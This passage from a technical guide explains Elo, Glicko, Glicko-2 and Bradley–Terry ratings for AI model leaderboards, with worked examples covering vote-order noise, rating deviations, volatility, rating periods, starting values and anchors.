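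Averaging ratings over 100 vote orders cuts the noise from vote order to a tenth. In the three-model test with K = 16, the ratings from single orders had a standard deviation of about 30 points, and the averages had a standard error of about 3. That error is large compared with a 7-point gap, so 100 orders may not be enough for close models. A later test found that even 1,000 orders may not stabilise the ranks.

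Ten orders can be too few, and running more takes only computing time. *HumorRank* (2026) ranked nine models by their jokes, using an AI judge instead of human voters. On one of its two benchmarks, with 14,400 judgements, the average of ten Elo runs put HumorGen-7B 25 points higher than a Bradley–Terry fit did and swapped the ranks of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT OSS 120B.

Averaging leaves a small bias, however many orders the program tries. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti (2024), in *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*, proved that ratings averaged over time come close to the true ratings when competitors' strengths are fixed, but the bias can be larger when K is larger. It arises because the win-probability curve flattens as the rating gap grows. When a gap fluctuates, increases raise the predicted win rate less than equal decreases lower it, so the average gap has to be slightly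 too large for the predictions to match the votes. For a 191-point gap and K = 16, the excess is a few points.

### Why Chatbot Arena's intervals were too wide

In Chatbot Arena's first months, LMSYS averaged Elo scores from 1,000 random orders of the votes, after trying to find a K that kept the ratings stable but still let new models climb quickly. Averaging gave consistent ratings, but LMSYS also calculated confidence intervals from the variation among the 1,000 runs, and it later judged these intervals too wide.

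The variation among runs shows how far one run can be from the average. The leaderboard published the average, which is much more stable. With K = 4, a 95% interval for a single run is about ±36 points, and collecting more votes doesn't make it narrower. For a model with 5,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, weighting all votes equally gives an interval of about ±10 points.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) repeats this mistake by recommending drawing 1,000 random samples of the votes, running Elo on each, and using the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Each run adds noise from vote order, so the interval is too wide for an averaged rating. In the second part of *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system*, intervals calculated this way overlap for many models, while those from a fit to all votes at once are much narrower.

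The standard error of the average across shuffles can understate the uncertainty, because it shrinks towards zero as the program tries more orders, even with no new votes. After 10,000 orders with K = 16, it would be about 0.3 points. But if two evenly matched models have 1,000 votes between them, chance in the votes alone gives the gap between their ratings a standard error of 11 points, which more shuffling can't reduce.

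## Computing Glicko and Glicko-2 ratings

*Lichess ratings are not Glicko-2* quotes an example from Glickman in which two chess players are both rated 1700. One has just returned after many years away, and the other plays every weekend. If the returning player wins, the US Chess Federation's version of Elo gives him 16 points and takes 16 from his opponent. But the returning player's rating is very uncertain, so it should rise a lot. The regular player's rating is based on many recent games, and a loss to someone of unknown strength is weak evidence against it, so it should fall only a little.

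AI leaderboards have the same problem because models join at different times. *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) used Chatbot Arena data in which one of the 57 models had 954 votes and another had 30,416. If all those votes had come from evenly matched pairs, with opponents of known strength, the standard errors of the two ratings would be about 11 points and 2 points, a difference that Elo does not record.

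Before Glicko, the Free Internet Chess Server (FICS) called players with fewer than 20 games "provisional" and the rest "established", and used a separate formula for each group. According to FICS's *The glicko rating system*, Glicko replaced both formulas with one that uses the two players' ratings and rating deviations (RDs).

### The steps of a Glicko update

Glicko uses a normal distribution to represent a competitor's strength given the votes so far. Its mean is the rating r and its standard deviation is the RD. This distribution is the Bayesian prior, which new votes update to a posterior that is not exactly normal. Glicko approximates the posterior with another normal distribution, so that a rating and an RD are again enough to describe the competitor's strength.

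A program runs the steps below once per rating period, treating all votes in the period as simultaneous. Glickman's *Glicko-Boost* gives the same formulas with an extra term for the advantage of playing white.

**1. Widen the RD for elapsed time.**

RD = min(√(RD_old² + c²), 350)

The constant c sets how much uncertainty one period adds, and 350 is the usual RD of a competitor with no votes. The correspondence chess federation ICCF (2025), whose rating system extends Glicko, uses c = 25, so one period raises an RD of 78 to 82. ICCF applies this increase at the start of a period, while Glickman describes applying it at the end, so a published RD may or may not include it.

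**2. Discount each opponent's uncertainty.**

q = ln 10 / 400 = 0.0057565

g(RD_j) = 1 / √(1 + 3q²RD_j² / π²)

Here RD_j is the opponent's RD. The logistic curve behind the win-probability formula has a standard deviation of 315 points on this scale, and the opponent's uncertainty adds to it. The formula for g is equivalent to 1/√(1 + (RD_j/315)²), which is 1 for an opponent whose strength is known exactly, 0.95 for an RD of 100 and 0.67 for an RD of 350.

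**3. Calculate the expected score for each vote.**

E_j = 1 / (1 + 10^(−g(RD_j)(r − r_j)/400))

This is Elo's formula with the rating gap multiplied by g. A competitor 200 points below its opponent has an expected score of 24% if the opponent's rating is exact. If the opponent's RD is 300, the expected score is 30%, because the opponent may be much weaker than its rating.

**4. Measure how much the votes reveal.**

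d² = 1 / (q² Σ g(RD_j)² E_j(1 − E_j))

The sum has one term per vote, so ten votes against the same opponent give ten terms. The result, d, is roughly the standard error the rating would have if these votes were the only evidence.

**5. Calculate the new RD and the new rating.**

RD′ = √(1 / (1/RD² + 1/d²))

r′ = r + q RD′² Σ g(RD_j)(s_j − E_j)

The score s_j is the same as S in Elo. The new RD combines the old evidence with the new, so votes always reduce it, regardless of who wins. Every competitor's update uses its opponents' ratings and RDs from before the period's votes.

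Two published versions of the RD formula leave out the square root, so they give the variance, which is the square of the RD. One is in the appendix by Daynauth and colleagues, which also leaves out the widening for time. The other is in *A Comparison of Rating Systems for Competitive Women's Beach Volleyball*, by Glickman, Hennessy and Bent, and Glickman invented the system. In the example below, a program that copied these formulas literally would report an RD of 22,922 instead of 151.

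### Glickman's worked example

A player rated 1500, with an RD of 200 after any widening, plays three games in one period. He beats the first opponent and loses to the other two.

| Opponent's rating and RD | Result | g | Expected score | g × (s − E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1400, RD 30 | Win | 0.995 | 0.639 | +0.359 |
| 1550, RD 100 | Loss | 0.953 | 0.432 | −0.412 |
| 1700, RD 300 | Loss | 0.724 | 0.303 | −0.219 |

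The last column adds up to −0.272. The terms g²E(1 − E) add up to 0.562, which makes d about 232 points. Combining that with the old RD of 200 gives

RD′ = √(1 / (1/200² + 1/231.7²)) = 151.4

The multiplier q RD′² is then 131.9, so the rating changes by 131.9 × (−0.272), or −36 points, to 1464. The win added 47 points, and the losses subtracted 54 and 29. The loss to the highest-rated opponent brought the smaller deduction, partly because it was less surprising and partly because that opponent's rating was so uncertain. Elo with K = 32 would have lowered the rating by only 10 points.

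The example is useful for checking new code. The open-source project gno.land uses the example's inputs to test its implementation of Glicko-2.

### A new model beats an established one

Suppose a new model with a rating of 1500 and an RD of 350 wins one vote against an established model with a rating of 1500 and an RD of 30.

| | Before | After one vote with Glicko | After one vote with Elo, K = 32 |
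|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 1500, RD 350 | 1675, RD 247 | 1516 |
| Established model | 1500, RD 30 | 1498, RD 30 | 1484 |

For the new model, g is 0.995 because its opponent's rating is well established. The expected score is 0.5 and d is 349, almost the same as the old RD. One vote therefore carries about as much information as the prior did, and the RD falls by a factor of nearly √2. The multiplier q RD′² is 352, so the rating changes by 352 × 0.995 × 0.5 = 175 points.

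For the established model, g is only 0.67 and the multiplier is 5.2, so it loses 1.7 points. Its RD falls by 0.05. Unlike in Elo, the winner's gain and the loser's loss can differ.

A rating of 1675 after one vote is still very uncertain, since a loss would have put the model at 1325. The rating's 95% interval, 1.96 RDs on either side, runs from 1191 to 2159. Predictions should also account for this uncertainty, so Glickman and colleagues put the combined RD of both competitors, √(RD_i² + RD_j²), into g when predicting a future vote. This gives the new model a 69% chance of beating the established one again, compared with 73% under the plain Elo formula.

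A leaderboard sorted by rating alone would put lucky newcomers at the top. *ChessArena* (Liu, He et al., 2025) uses Glicko to rate language models that play chess against each other, and displays a model only once its RD is 100 or less. The paper reports that this takes about 30 games. Twelve games would be enough if every opponent had the same rating as the new model and an RD of 30, but the RD falls more slowly when the players are unevenly matched or the opponents' ratings are less certain.

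### The K-factor as a frozen RD

In Glicko's rating formula, q RD′² g(RD_j) stands where Elo has K. When the opponent's rating is well known, g is close to 1, and a K-factor corresponds to an RD of √(K/q):

| K | Matching RD |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13 |
| 4 | 26 |
| 16 | 53 |
| 32 | 75 |

An Elo program with K = 32 therefore always treats every rating as uncertain by about 75 points. In Glicko, the equivalent K falls as votes come in. The next table follows a new model whose opponents all have the same rating as the model and an RD of 30. The calculation does not increase RD for elapsed time.

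| Votes received | RD | Equivalent K at the latest vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 350 | none yet |
| 1 | 247 | 350 |
| 10 | 105 | 63 |
| 30 | 63 | 23 |
| 100 | 35 | 6.9 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 0.7 |

The equivalent K drops below 32 after about 21 votes and below 4 after about 175, so any constant K is too small for a new model and too large for a fixed model with thousands of votes. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) used K = 32 to rank conversations, with an AI model making 10,000 comparisons in each of five scenarios. This K suits a conversation with about 20 comparisons. Du and colleagues chose K = 4 for their speech models to limit the influence of noisy judgements, but a new model's rating then moves as slowly as if it already had about 175 votes.

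With c = 0, the equivalent K keeps shrinking, roughly as 695 divided by the number of votes. A decline like this lets the errors of a vote-by-vote system shrink toward zero. Increasing the RD for elapsed time stops the decline, and so does setting a minimum RD. Liu and colleagues set a minimum of 50, which keeps the equivalent K from falling below about 14 against opponents with well-established ratings.

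### Votes in a batch and votes one at a time

In the Elo section's example, F beat G, F beat H, G beat H and G beat F. Whichever of F and G won the last vote finished 3.6 points ahead of the other.

If all three models start at 1000 with an RD of 350 and the four votes form one rating period, Glicko rates both F and G at 1100 and H at 753. The order of the votes can't affect the results, because every calculation uses the ratings from before the period.

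If each vote is its own rating period, the order of the votes matters more than it did with Elo. G finishes at 1153 and F at 1065, and reversing the order swaps their ratings. The 88-point gap is large because Glicko changes ratings more when the RD is high, but it is well within the uncertainty, since both RDs are still above 220.

When games are processed one at a time, their order affects the ratings mainly because the opponents' ratings are changing too. In Glickman's three-game example, where the opponents' ratings stay fixed, processing the games individually gives 1464.2 in the listed order and 1464.0 in reverse, compared with 1464.1 for the batch. With fixed opponents, the shrinking RD gives early and late games almost the same total influence.

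One drawback of updating in batches is that a competitor's update doesn't account for its opponents' other votes in the same period. Glickman dealt with this in Glicko-Boost by running the update twice. The second pass starts again from the competitor's old rating but uses the opponents' ratings and RDs from the first pass. In his hypothetical tournament, a player who started at 2255 dropped to 2051 on the first pass but only to 2075 on the second, because the opponents who beat him had turned out to be stronger than their old ratings indicated.

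### What Glicko approximates

A full Bayesian calculation would consider all possible combinations of strengths for all competitors at once. Glicko takes several shortcuts to avoid it.

Glicko finds each new rating with one step of the Newton–Raphson method, using the slope and curvature of the log-posterior at the old rating to estimate where the peak is. ICCF describes this method for its own extension, which it derives in a similar way. The estimate is accurate when the RD is small, but less so for a newcomer. In the example of the new model's first win, an exact calculation for that model alone, with the same discount for its opponent's uncertainty, gives an average gain of 212 points and a standard deviation of 278. Glicko gives 175 and 247, so it raises the rating too little and understates the uncertainty.

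The more serious shortcut is that Glicko treats all strengths as independent and updates each competitor separately. Suppose two new models, both starting at 1500 with an RD of 350, play only each other and split 1,000 votes evenly. If a program processes the votes one at a time without widening the RDs between them, both RDs fall to about 11. But the votes show only that the two models are equally strong. Both could be excellent or terrible compared with the rest of the leaderboard. Calculated exactly, the standard deviation of each model's strength is still 247 points.

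By contrast, the RDs overstate the uncertainty in the gap between the two models. Treating the ratings as independent gives the gap a standard deviation of 11 × √2, or about 16 points, when the exact figure is 11. A joint calculation would include the positive correlation between the two strengths, which Glicko doesn't store. A low RD on a leaderboard therefore doesn't guarantee that enough votes link a model to the others.

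Ties produce a milder error. Glicko counts a tie as half a win but calculates d as if every vote were a win or a loss, which overstates how much scores vary when ties are common. For two equal models that tie 35% of the time, the variance of a score is 0.1625, not 0.25, so an RD based on many such votes is about 24% too large. ICCF extended Glicko to model draws, setting the chance of a draw at 60% between two players rated 1500 and 80% between two rated 2500. Chess players of equal strength draw more often as they get better, but there is no reason to expect the same pattern for AI outputs, where ties also depend on the prompt and the question put to the judges.

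### Volatility in Glicko-2

Glicko uses the same constant c to increase every competitor's RD. That suits players whose strength changes slowly, but some, especially young ones, improve suddenly, and Glickman designed Glicko-2 for them. Glickman (2001), in *Dynamic paired comparison models with stochastic variances*, points out that models with a fixed variance for changes in strength don't allow for sudden changes. Glicko-2 gives each competitor its own version of c, the volatility σ, and re-estimates it after every period.

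The calculation uses a different scale, on which μ = (r − 1500)/173.7178 and φ = RD/173.7178. The usual starting volatility of 0.06 then corresponds to 10.4 rating points per period. From the period's votes, the program calculates

v = 1 / Σ g_j² E_j(1 − E_j)

Δ = v Σ g_j(s_j − E_j)

Δ is the change in strength that the votes alone would suggest, and v is the variance of that estimate. If the old rating, RD and volatility were right, Δ² should be about φ² + v + σ² on average. The new volatility σ′ rises if Δ² is larger than this and falls if it is smaller. Writing x for ln σ′², the program searches for the x that satisfies

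(x − ln σ²)/τ² = e^x (Δ² − φ² − v − e^x) / (2(φ² + v + e^x)²)

The constant τ controls how easily the volatility can change. The model assumes that ln σ² takes a random step between periods, with standard deviation τ. A small τ makes the left side grow quickly as x moves away from its old value, so the volatility stays close to where it was. The comments in gno.land's *glicko2.gno* repeat Glickman's guidance that reasonable values lie between 0.3 and 1.2 and that the operator should test which one predicts best.

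After the search, the program increases φ to √(φ² + σ′²) and updates the rating and RD as in Glicko. In Glickman's three-game example, Δ² is 0.23, well below its expected value of 3.11. The results were therefore unsurprising, and with τ = 0.5 the volatility falls very slightly, from 0.06 to 0.059996. The final rating is again 1464 and the RD is 151.5.

The date of older code is worth checking because the code may predate two changes. According to his website, *Glicko Ratings*, Glickman corrected the search procedure in February 2012 to make it stable and changed one inequality sign in March 2022.

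A more surprising result shows how much τ matters. Suppose a company quietly improves a hosted model with a rating of 1500, an RD of 30 and a volatility of 0.06. In the next period, the model wins 70 of 100 votes against models with the same rating and RD. Based on the votes alone, the estimated rise is 140 points, about three times the typical discrepancy of 47.

| Setting | New volatility | Rise in rating |
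|---|---|---|
| Plain Glicko, c = 0 | none | 59 |
| Glicko-2, τ = 0.3 | 0.0605 | 63 |
| Glicko-2, τ = 1.2 | 0.073 | 65 |

Even the largest recommended τ adds only 6 points to the rise that plain Glicko gives without widening the RD. Volatility can matter more if surprising results continue for several periods, but it detects a single abrupt change slowly. If the operator knows about the change, giving the model a new entry with a large RD would work much faster.

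Volatility also added little in a sport where strengths do change. Glickman and colleagues fitted the systems to 10,814 women's beach volleyball matches from 2007 to 2014, using three-month rating periods. The best τ was about 0.013, far below the recommended range, so the fitted volatilities hardly changed. Glicko's prediction error (log loss) was 1.1% lower than Elo's on the later matches that they used to choose the settings, and Glicko-2 reduced it by only another 0.04%.

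### Volatility for a model that doesn't change

A model with fixed weights has a true volatility of zero if the voters and prompts also stay the same. The quality of its outputs may still vary from prompt to prompt, but volatility doesn't measure that variation, which the win probability already covers. For example, a model that wins half its votes because it is excellent at code and bad at poetry produces the same mix of wins and losses as one that is average at both.

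A model's estimated volatility in Glicko-2 could rise even if the model hasn't changed. This could happen if one period had mostly coding prompts and the next had mostly poems. It could also happen if a few judges cast most of the votes in a period, since their shared tastes would make the model's total score differ from its expected score by more than chance would explain. A rise in volatility may be a useful warning, but it doesn't show whether the model, the prompts or the judges changed.

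Volatility also does harm when a model's strength is constant, because it widens the RD every period. At a volatility of 0.06, a model that gets 100 votes per period against evenly matched opponents with precisely known ratings will never have an RD below about 18.

The effect is much larger when every vote is its own period. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* includes Glicko-2 among online systems, which update after each vote, and Lichess similarly rates chess games one at a time. With one vote per period and a volatility of 0.06, the RD settles at about 60 points, which corresponds to an Elo K-factor of about 20. The volatility can't correct this quickly, because a single vote between evenly matched models provides little information about it. With τ = 0.5, 10,000 such votes would lower it by less than 2%. A fixed model's rating would keep fluctuating almost as it does in Elo, even though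 Glicko-2 stores an RD. For pinned model versions, plain Glicko with c at or near zero avoids this and needs no search for σ′.

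## Choosing starting values and rating periods

An Elo program needs a starting rating for every competitor before the first vote. Glicko also needs a starting RD, a value for the constant c, and a rule for dividing the votes into rating periods. Most of the values in use come from chess or video games.

The usual Glicko-2 starting values are a rating of 1500, an RD of 350 and a volatility of 0.06. Researchers have also used them in AI, for example in *Enhancing Classifier Evaluation* (2025), which rates programs that sort data into categories. The skillratings code library uses the same rating and RD for plain Glicko in *glicko.rs*. PlayerRatings, a package for the statistics language R, has defaults roughly optimised for a set of chess games. Glickman also fitted the starting values of Glicko-Boost to chess results. ICCF starts players at 1800 unless they have a rating from elsewhere. For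 AI rankings, Du and colleagues started Elo at 1000, as Chatbot Arena's public code does.

| System | Starting rating | Starting uncertainty | Uncertainty added over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glicko-2, usual values | 1500 | RD 350 | volatility 0.06, or 10.4 points per period |
| skillratings, Glicko | 1500 | RD 350 | c = 63.2 |
| PlayerRatings, Glicko | 2200 | RD 300 | c = 15 |
| Glicko-Boost | 1946 | RD 250 | depends on rating and RD |
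| ICCF | 1800 | RD 250 | c = 25, up to an RD of 120 |
| Du and colleagues, Elo | 1000 | none | none |
| TrueSkill | 25 | 8.33 | 0.083 per match |

### What only shifts the scale

In Elo and Glicko, the choice between 1000 and 1500 is cosmetic if everyone gets the same start, because the formulas use only differences.

TrueSkill's numbers look different mainly because it uses different units. A third standard setting, 4.17, is the variation in a competitor's performance around its mean, a variation that Elo set at 200 points. Multiplying all three settings by 48 gives a mean of 1200, a starting deviation of 400 and a performance variation of 200, so TrueSkill starts with about as much uncertainty as Glicko. To make TrueSkill ratings look like Elo ratings, an operator has to rescale all three settings and the uncertainty added per match by the same factor.

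The ICCF system is an exception because it assumes stronger players draw more often. Its formulas give two players rated 1800 a 67% chance of a draw, but two players rated 1000 a 48% chance. Lowering everyone's starting rating by 800 points would therefore change how much information each game provides about the players.

Starting every model at the same Elo rating can still distort the ranking when some models have more votes than others. Suppose K is 4 and everyone starts at 1000. Model X has a true rating of 1100 but only 50 votes, while model Y has a true rating of 1060 and 400 votes. If their opponents are correctly rated 1000, X will have reached about 1025 on average and Y about 1054, so Y ranks higher only because more votes have moved it further from its starting value.

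The starting RD can change the ranking too, because it affects how far the first votes move a rating. A vote between two equally rated models, where the opponent's rating is precisely known, carries as much information as a rating with an RD of 347. The starting rating therefore has the weight of (347/RD)² such votes, which is about one vote for an RD of 350, two for 250 and twelve for 100.

Ideally, the starting RD would equal the standard deviation of new models' true strengths, which an operator can estimate from earlier models once they have enough votes. An RD of 350 is probably too large for most AI leaderboards. The sixteen models on LMSYS's December 2023 leaderboard spanned 201 points, while an RD of 350 implies a 95% range of almost 1,400 points. With a starting RD of 100, a new model that beats an equally rated, established one gains 26 points instead of 175. The starting RD hardly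 matters after a few hundred votes.

### How fast the start fades

Suppose a model's starting rating is 100 points too low, and it then faces opponents whose ratings are correct and close to its own true rating. On average, this much of the error remains:

| Votes | Glicko, starting RD 350, c = 0 | Elo, K = 4 | Elo, K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 points | 94 points | 62 points |
| 100 | 1 point | 56 points | 1 point |
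| 1,000 | 0.1 points | 0.3 points | 0 points |

In Glicko, the starting rating loses influence quickly because it counts as only one vote among all the others. Elo with K = 4 corrects a poor starting rating slowly, removing only 0.6% of the remaining error per vote. With K = 32, Elo corrects it quickly too, but the rating keeps fluctuating however many votes are added.

Du and colleagues used a small set of human votes, 463 to 584 per dimension, to rate ten speech models and a human reference separately on three dimensions. Each rating therefore comes from about 100 votes. With K = 4 and random pairing, that many votes would move a competitor's rating only about halfway from the starting value of 1000 to its true value. The overall ratings run from 938 to 1049, so the true gap between the top and bottom models could easily be twice those 111 points.

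Averaging Elo over many random vote orders doesn't stop ratings from staying too close to the starting value, because every run starts there and has the same number of votes to move them. The remedies are to collect more votes, use a larger K while a competitor is new, switch to Glicko, or fit all votes at once.

### Periods that are too long

Glicko updates each competitor's rating using the opponents' ratings from before the period. If every competitor is new, those ratings are all the same, so loading a finished set of votes as one period produces ratings that don't depend on whom each competitor faced.

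The three imaginary chatbots from the beginning illustrate the problem. B had the highest win rate only because it mostly faced C, the weakest. The table compares the correct Bradley–Terry ratings with three Glicko calculations that start everyone at 1000 with an RD of 350 and set c to zero.

| | Bradley–Terry | Glicko, one period | Glicko, one period, two passes | Glicko, two periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
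| A | 1127 | 1134 | 1263 | 1197 |
| B | 1057 | 1172 | 988 | 1063 |
| C | 816 | 688 | 931 | 826 |

With a single rating period, Glicko mistakenly ranks B first, as the plain tally does, because every expected score is 0.5 and a win against C counts as much as a win against A. More votes would only make the mistake look more certain. With ten times as many votes in the same proportions, B would still lead A by 37 points, and the standard deviation of that gap, calculated from their RDs, would be only 18.

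Glickman's two-pass method, which repeats the update with the opponents' new ratings, puts A first but makes its lead far too large. He designed it for a pool in which most players already had informative ratings. Splitting the votes into two equal periods works better here. The first period still puts B ahead, but the second uses the first period's ratings and corrects the order. A then leads B by 134 points, still well above the correct 70.

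This problem is worst when a leaderboard launches, so the first few periods should be short. Later, a new model mostly meets opponents that already have useful ratings, so longer periods do less harm.

### Periods that are too short

Making every vote its own period avoids that trap but makes the order of the votes matter. It also causes trouble if the program adds c after every vote. A common way to choose c is to decide how many idle periods should turn a typical RD of 50 back into 350:

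c = √((350² − 50²) / number of periods)

For 100 periods, c is 34.6. That may be reasonable for a chess player and monthly periods, since 100 months is more than eight years. But if a period is one vote, the program treats a model as almost unknown again after the time it takes to collect 100 votes. The RD eventually stops falling, when the uncertainty added each period equals the uncertainty the new votes remove. The table gives the lowest RD a model can reach when all its opponents have the same rating as the model and their ratings are known exactly. With less certain opponents, the RD stays higher.

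| c | Idle periods from RD 50 to 350 | Lowest RD, 1 vote per period | 15 votes per period | 100 votes per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 533 | 71 | 35 | 21 |
| 25 | 192 | 92 | 44 | 25 |
| 34.6 | 100 | 107 | 51 | 27 |
| 63.2 | 30 | 142 | 63 | 31 |

With c = 34.6 and one vote per period, the RD never falls below 107. At that RD, ratings move as in Elo with a K-factor of about 66. With the skillratings default of c = 63.2, the equivalent K-factor is about 115, and one win over an equally rated opponent adds 58 points.

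The library's own tests show the effect on the three games of Glickman's worked example:

| How often the program adds c = 63.2 | Rating | RD |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1464 | 151 |
| Once, for the whole period | 1462 | 155 |
| Before each of the three games | 1449 | 172 |

Nearly all the difference comes from adding c three times, since rating the games one at a time without c also gives 1464. A comment in the code instead attributes the difference to rating the games one at a time rather than together.

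For Glicko-2, Glickman recommends an average of at least 10 to 15 games per player in each rating period. glicko2.js, a JavaScript version of the system, quotes this recommendation in its advice not to update after every match. Lichess does update after every game, and it also sets a minimum RD. *Lichess ratings are not Glicko-2* reports that Lichess has lowered this minimum to steady the ratings of active players.

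For a new AI leaderboard, rating periods with about 15 votes per competitor are a sensible start. Once the ratings have settled, the operator can switch to fixed calendar periods, such as a week, if most competitors still get at least that many votes. Calendar periods also make c easier to interpret, because it then describes change over time rather than per vote.

### Setting c for fixed and hosted models

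For a model with fixed weights, c should be zero. This also applies to retired models, whose RDs would otherwise grow every week even though the models hadn't changed.

A positive c is appropriate for a hosted model that its developer may change without notice, because the model's strength may change between rating periods. The value of c² should equal the variance these changes add per period. With weekly periods, if changes are typically 30 points in either direction and happen about once every 26 weeks, the variance added per week is 30²/26, or about 35, so c is about 6.

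Suppose a model gets 100 votes a week. With c = 6, its RD settles at about 14. With c = 0, its RD would fall to about 5 after a year, but if the model then improved by 30 points, its rating would take about another year to reflect half of that improvement. With c = 6, it would take about four weeks.

Nobody knows how large or frequent silent changes will be, so the 30 points and 26 weeks are guesses. A better method is to run the system with several values of c and keep the one that best predicts each following week's votes. PlayerRatings' defaults and Glickman's settings for Glicko-Boost come from this kind of comparison. An operator can use a positive c for hosted models and zero for fixed ones in the same ranking, though PlayerRatings accepts only one value of c per run.

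ICCF's limit on how far inactivity can raise a player's RD is also useful for hosted models, because an old rating may be out of date but is usually still a better guide than no rating. ICCF players start with an RD of 250, but inactivity can raise an established player's RD only to 120, which takes 14 periods from an RD of 78.

A version that the developer announces should get its own entry, which raises the question of where that entry should start.

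### Starting a new version from its predecessor

A new version will often be about as good as the old one, so the old rating may be a better guess than 1500. The danger lies in copying the old RD as well. Suppose a new version is 60 points better than its predecessor but starts from the predecessor's rating:

| Starting RD | Counts as | Error after 100 votes | Error after 1,000 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
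| 350 | 1 vote | 0.6 points | 0.1 points |
| 100 | 12 votes | 6 points | 0.7 points |
| 50 | 48 votes | 20 points | 3 points |
| 11 | 1,000 votes | 55 points | 30 points |

The new version's RD should reflect how much successive versions have differed in the past. An old version with 1,000 votes may have an RD of 11, but that measures only the uncertainty in the old version's rating. US Chess similarly limits the weight it gives to borrowed ratings. When it converts a World Chess Federation rating for a player who has no US Chess rating, it treats the result as based on 10 games if the original rating is over 2150 and on 5 if it is lower. By the formula above, those correspond to RDs of about 110 and 155.

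Adding a bonus for expected progress to a new model's starting rating is risky, because a newer model can do worse than an older one. In the Arena votes that Boubdir and colleagues used, Claude-1 beat the later Claude-2.1 in 59% of votes, which puts Claude-2.1 63 points lower.

Different starting values can also be unfair. If two companies release equally good models and voters treat them identically, the model with the better predecessor will rank higher until the effect of its starting value fades. One solution is to use the informed starting values only to choose which pairs to show voters, and to calculate the published ratings from a common starting value.

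### Starting from benchmarks and other votes

Benchmark scores, votes on other tasks and judgements by AI models can also inform a rating. The system described in *POLYRATING* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) uses all three. It extends the Bradley–Terry model and gives each AI model a base rating plus an adjustment for each task. The adjustments are assumed to be normally distributed around zero, so a model's rating for a task stays close to its base rating when there are few votes on that task. With more votes, it can move further away.

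To include a benchmark, Polyrating turns each question into comparisons. A model that answered correctly beats every model that didn't, and two models tie if both were right or both were wrong. The resulting win rates need rescaling. On an easy benchmark, for example, even weak models answer most questions correctly, so strong models can't beat them often and the ratings bunch together. Polyrating learns the amount of rescaling from the human votes.

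Dekoninck and colleagues tested the savings on Chatbot Arena votes, measuring how well the ratings predicted votes that they had held back. These were the savings, compared with a separate fit, at 10,000 human votes:

| New ratings for | Extra information | Saving in human votes |
|---|---|---|
| Hard questions | votes on other tasks | 77% |
| Chinese questions | votes on other tasks | 58% |
| Coding questions | votes on other tasks | 38% |
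| General questions | a benchmark, MixEval-Hard | 41% |
| General questions | judgements by an AI model | 38% |
| Coding questions in Chinese | votes on Chinese and coding questions | 25% |

A 77% reduction means the operator needs only about a quarter of the votes. But the reduction varies a lot depending on how closely the extra information agrees with the new votes. Polyrating partly protects against poor information by using the available votes to test how far the task adjustments should be allowed to move. An operator who converts a benchmark score directly into a starting rating has no such protection.

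Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, show how a helpful starting value can become harmful. They ranked 20 models on four mathematics competitions with 30 questions each. Each model answered every question 80 times with some randomness, and they used the ranking by average accuracy as the reference. They then tried to recover that ranking from a single random answer per question, starting from each model's "greedy" answers, which a model produces by always picking the most likely next piece of text.

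The greedy start made the rankings 16% to 52% less variable from one sample to the next. It also gave the best agreement with the reference on three competitions, but didn't help on the hardest one. When all four were pooled, the rankings varied less but were further from the reference. Agreement was 0.786 with the greedy start and 0.865 without it, on a scale where 1 means an identical order. These rankings used graded answers, not human votes, but starting values taken from a benchmark can fail for the same reason if people don't prefer the models that score well on it.

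### Fixing an anchor

Keeping a leaderboard's ratings stable requires an anchor, a competitor whose rating stays fixed. The simplest method is to calculate all the ratings and then add the same constant to each so that the anchor gets its fixed value. This doesn't change the order of the competitors or the gaps between their ratings.

A good anchor has fixed weights, remains available, and has many votes against many opponents. If the anchor were a hosted model that improved by 30 points without notice, every other model would appear to drop by 30. Using the average of several fixed models as the anchor reduces dependence on any one of them. Human-made work can also be an anchor.

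The anchor matters more when people compare ratings across separate leaderboards. Chatbot Arena anchored its ratings by setting Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct to 1114. Dekoninck and colleagues applied this anchor to separate rankings for each task and compared the results with Polyrating's. The table shows how many points each model gained or lost on Chinese questions relative to its overall rating.

| Model | Mixtral fixed at 1114 | Polyrating |
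|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +52 | −3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +45 | −19 |
| Yi-Large-Preview | +84 | +37 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | −32 | −51 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 0 | −37 |

With the fixed anchor, GPT-4o and Claude seem much better at Chinese than at other tasks. This is because Mixtral is relatively weak at Chinese, so fixing its rating at 1114 raises the other models' Chinese ratings. Polyrating avoids depending on one model by assuming that adjustments centre on zero, but this is also a convention. If every model were worse at Chinese by the same amount, the votes couldn't show it, as Dekoninck and colleagues acknowledge.

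### Testing whether the starting values matter

An operator can check all these choices by rerunning the same votes with different settings. The first rerun should add 500 to every starting rating. In Elo and ordinary Glicko, this should leave the gaps between ratings unchanged, and any change means the code has an error.

Next, the program should repeat the calculation 100 times, each time giving every competitor a new random starting rating, for example from a normal curve with a standard deviation of 100 points. It should then subtract each run's average rating from the ratings in that run. The spread in a competitor's rating across runs shows how much it still depends on the start, and should be small compared with the uncertainty from the votes. With that example spread and 100 informative votes, it would be about 1 point for Glicko with a starting RD of 350, against a final RD of 35,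 and about 56 points for Elo with K = 4.

The operator can also rerun the ratings with starting RDs of 100 and 350, with half and double the chosen c, and with periods of a day, a week and a month. If two competitors swap places in any of these runs, their order depends on the settings, and the operator should collect more votes or list them as tied.

The speech ranking by Du and colleagues would probably fail the random-start test. Kimi-Audio finished ninth of eleven with an overall rating of 973. If it had started at 1100 on each dimension and the other models at 1000, it would have finished roughly 55 points higher on the same votes, enough for fifth place.

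## Fitting all votes at once, and which system predicts votes best

A Bradley–Terry fit uses the full record of votes to find the one set of ratings that fits them all best. It needs no K-factor or rating periods, and its result doesn't depend on starting values. The method suits most AI leaderboards, because their operators have the full vote history and most of their models don't change.

### The Bradley–Terry likelihood

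The likelihood is the product of the probabilities that a proposed set of ratings gives to the recorded votes. Programs work with its logarithm:

ln L = Σ [w_ij ln P_ij + w_ji ln P_ji]

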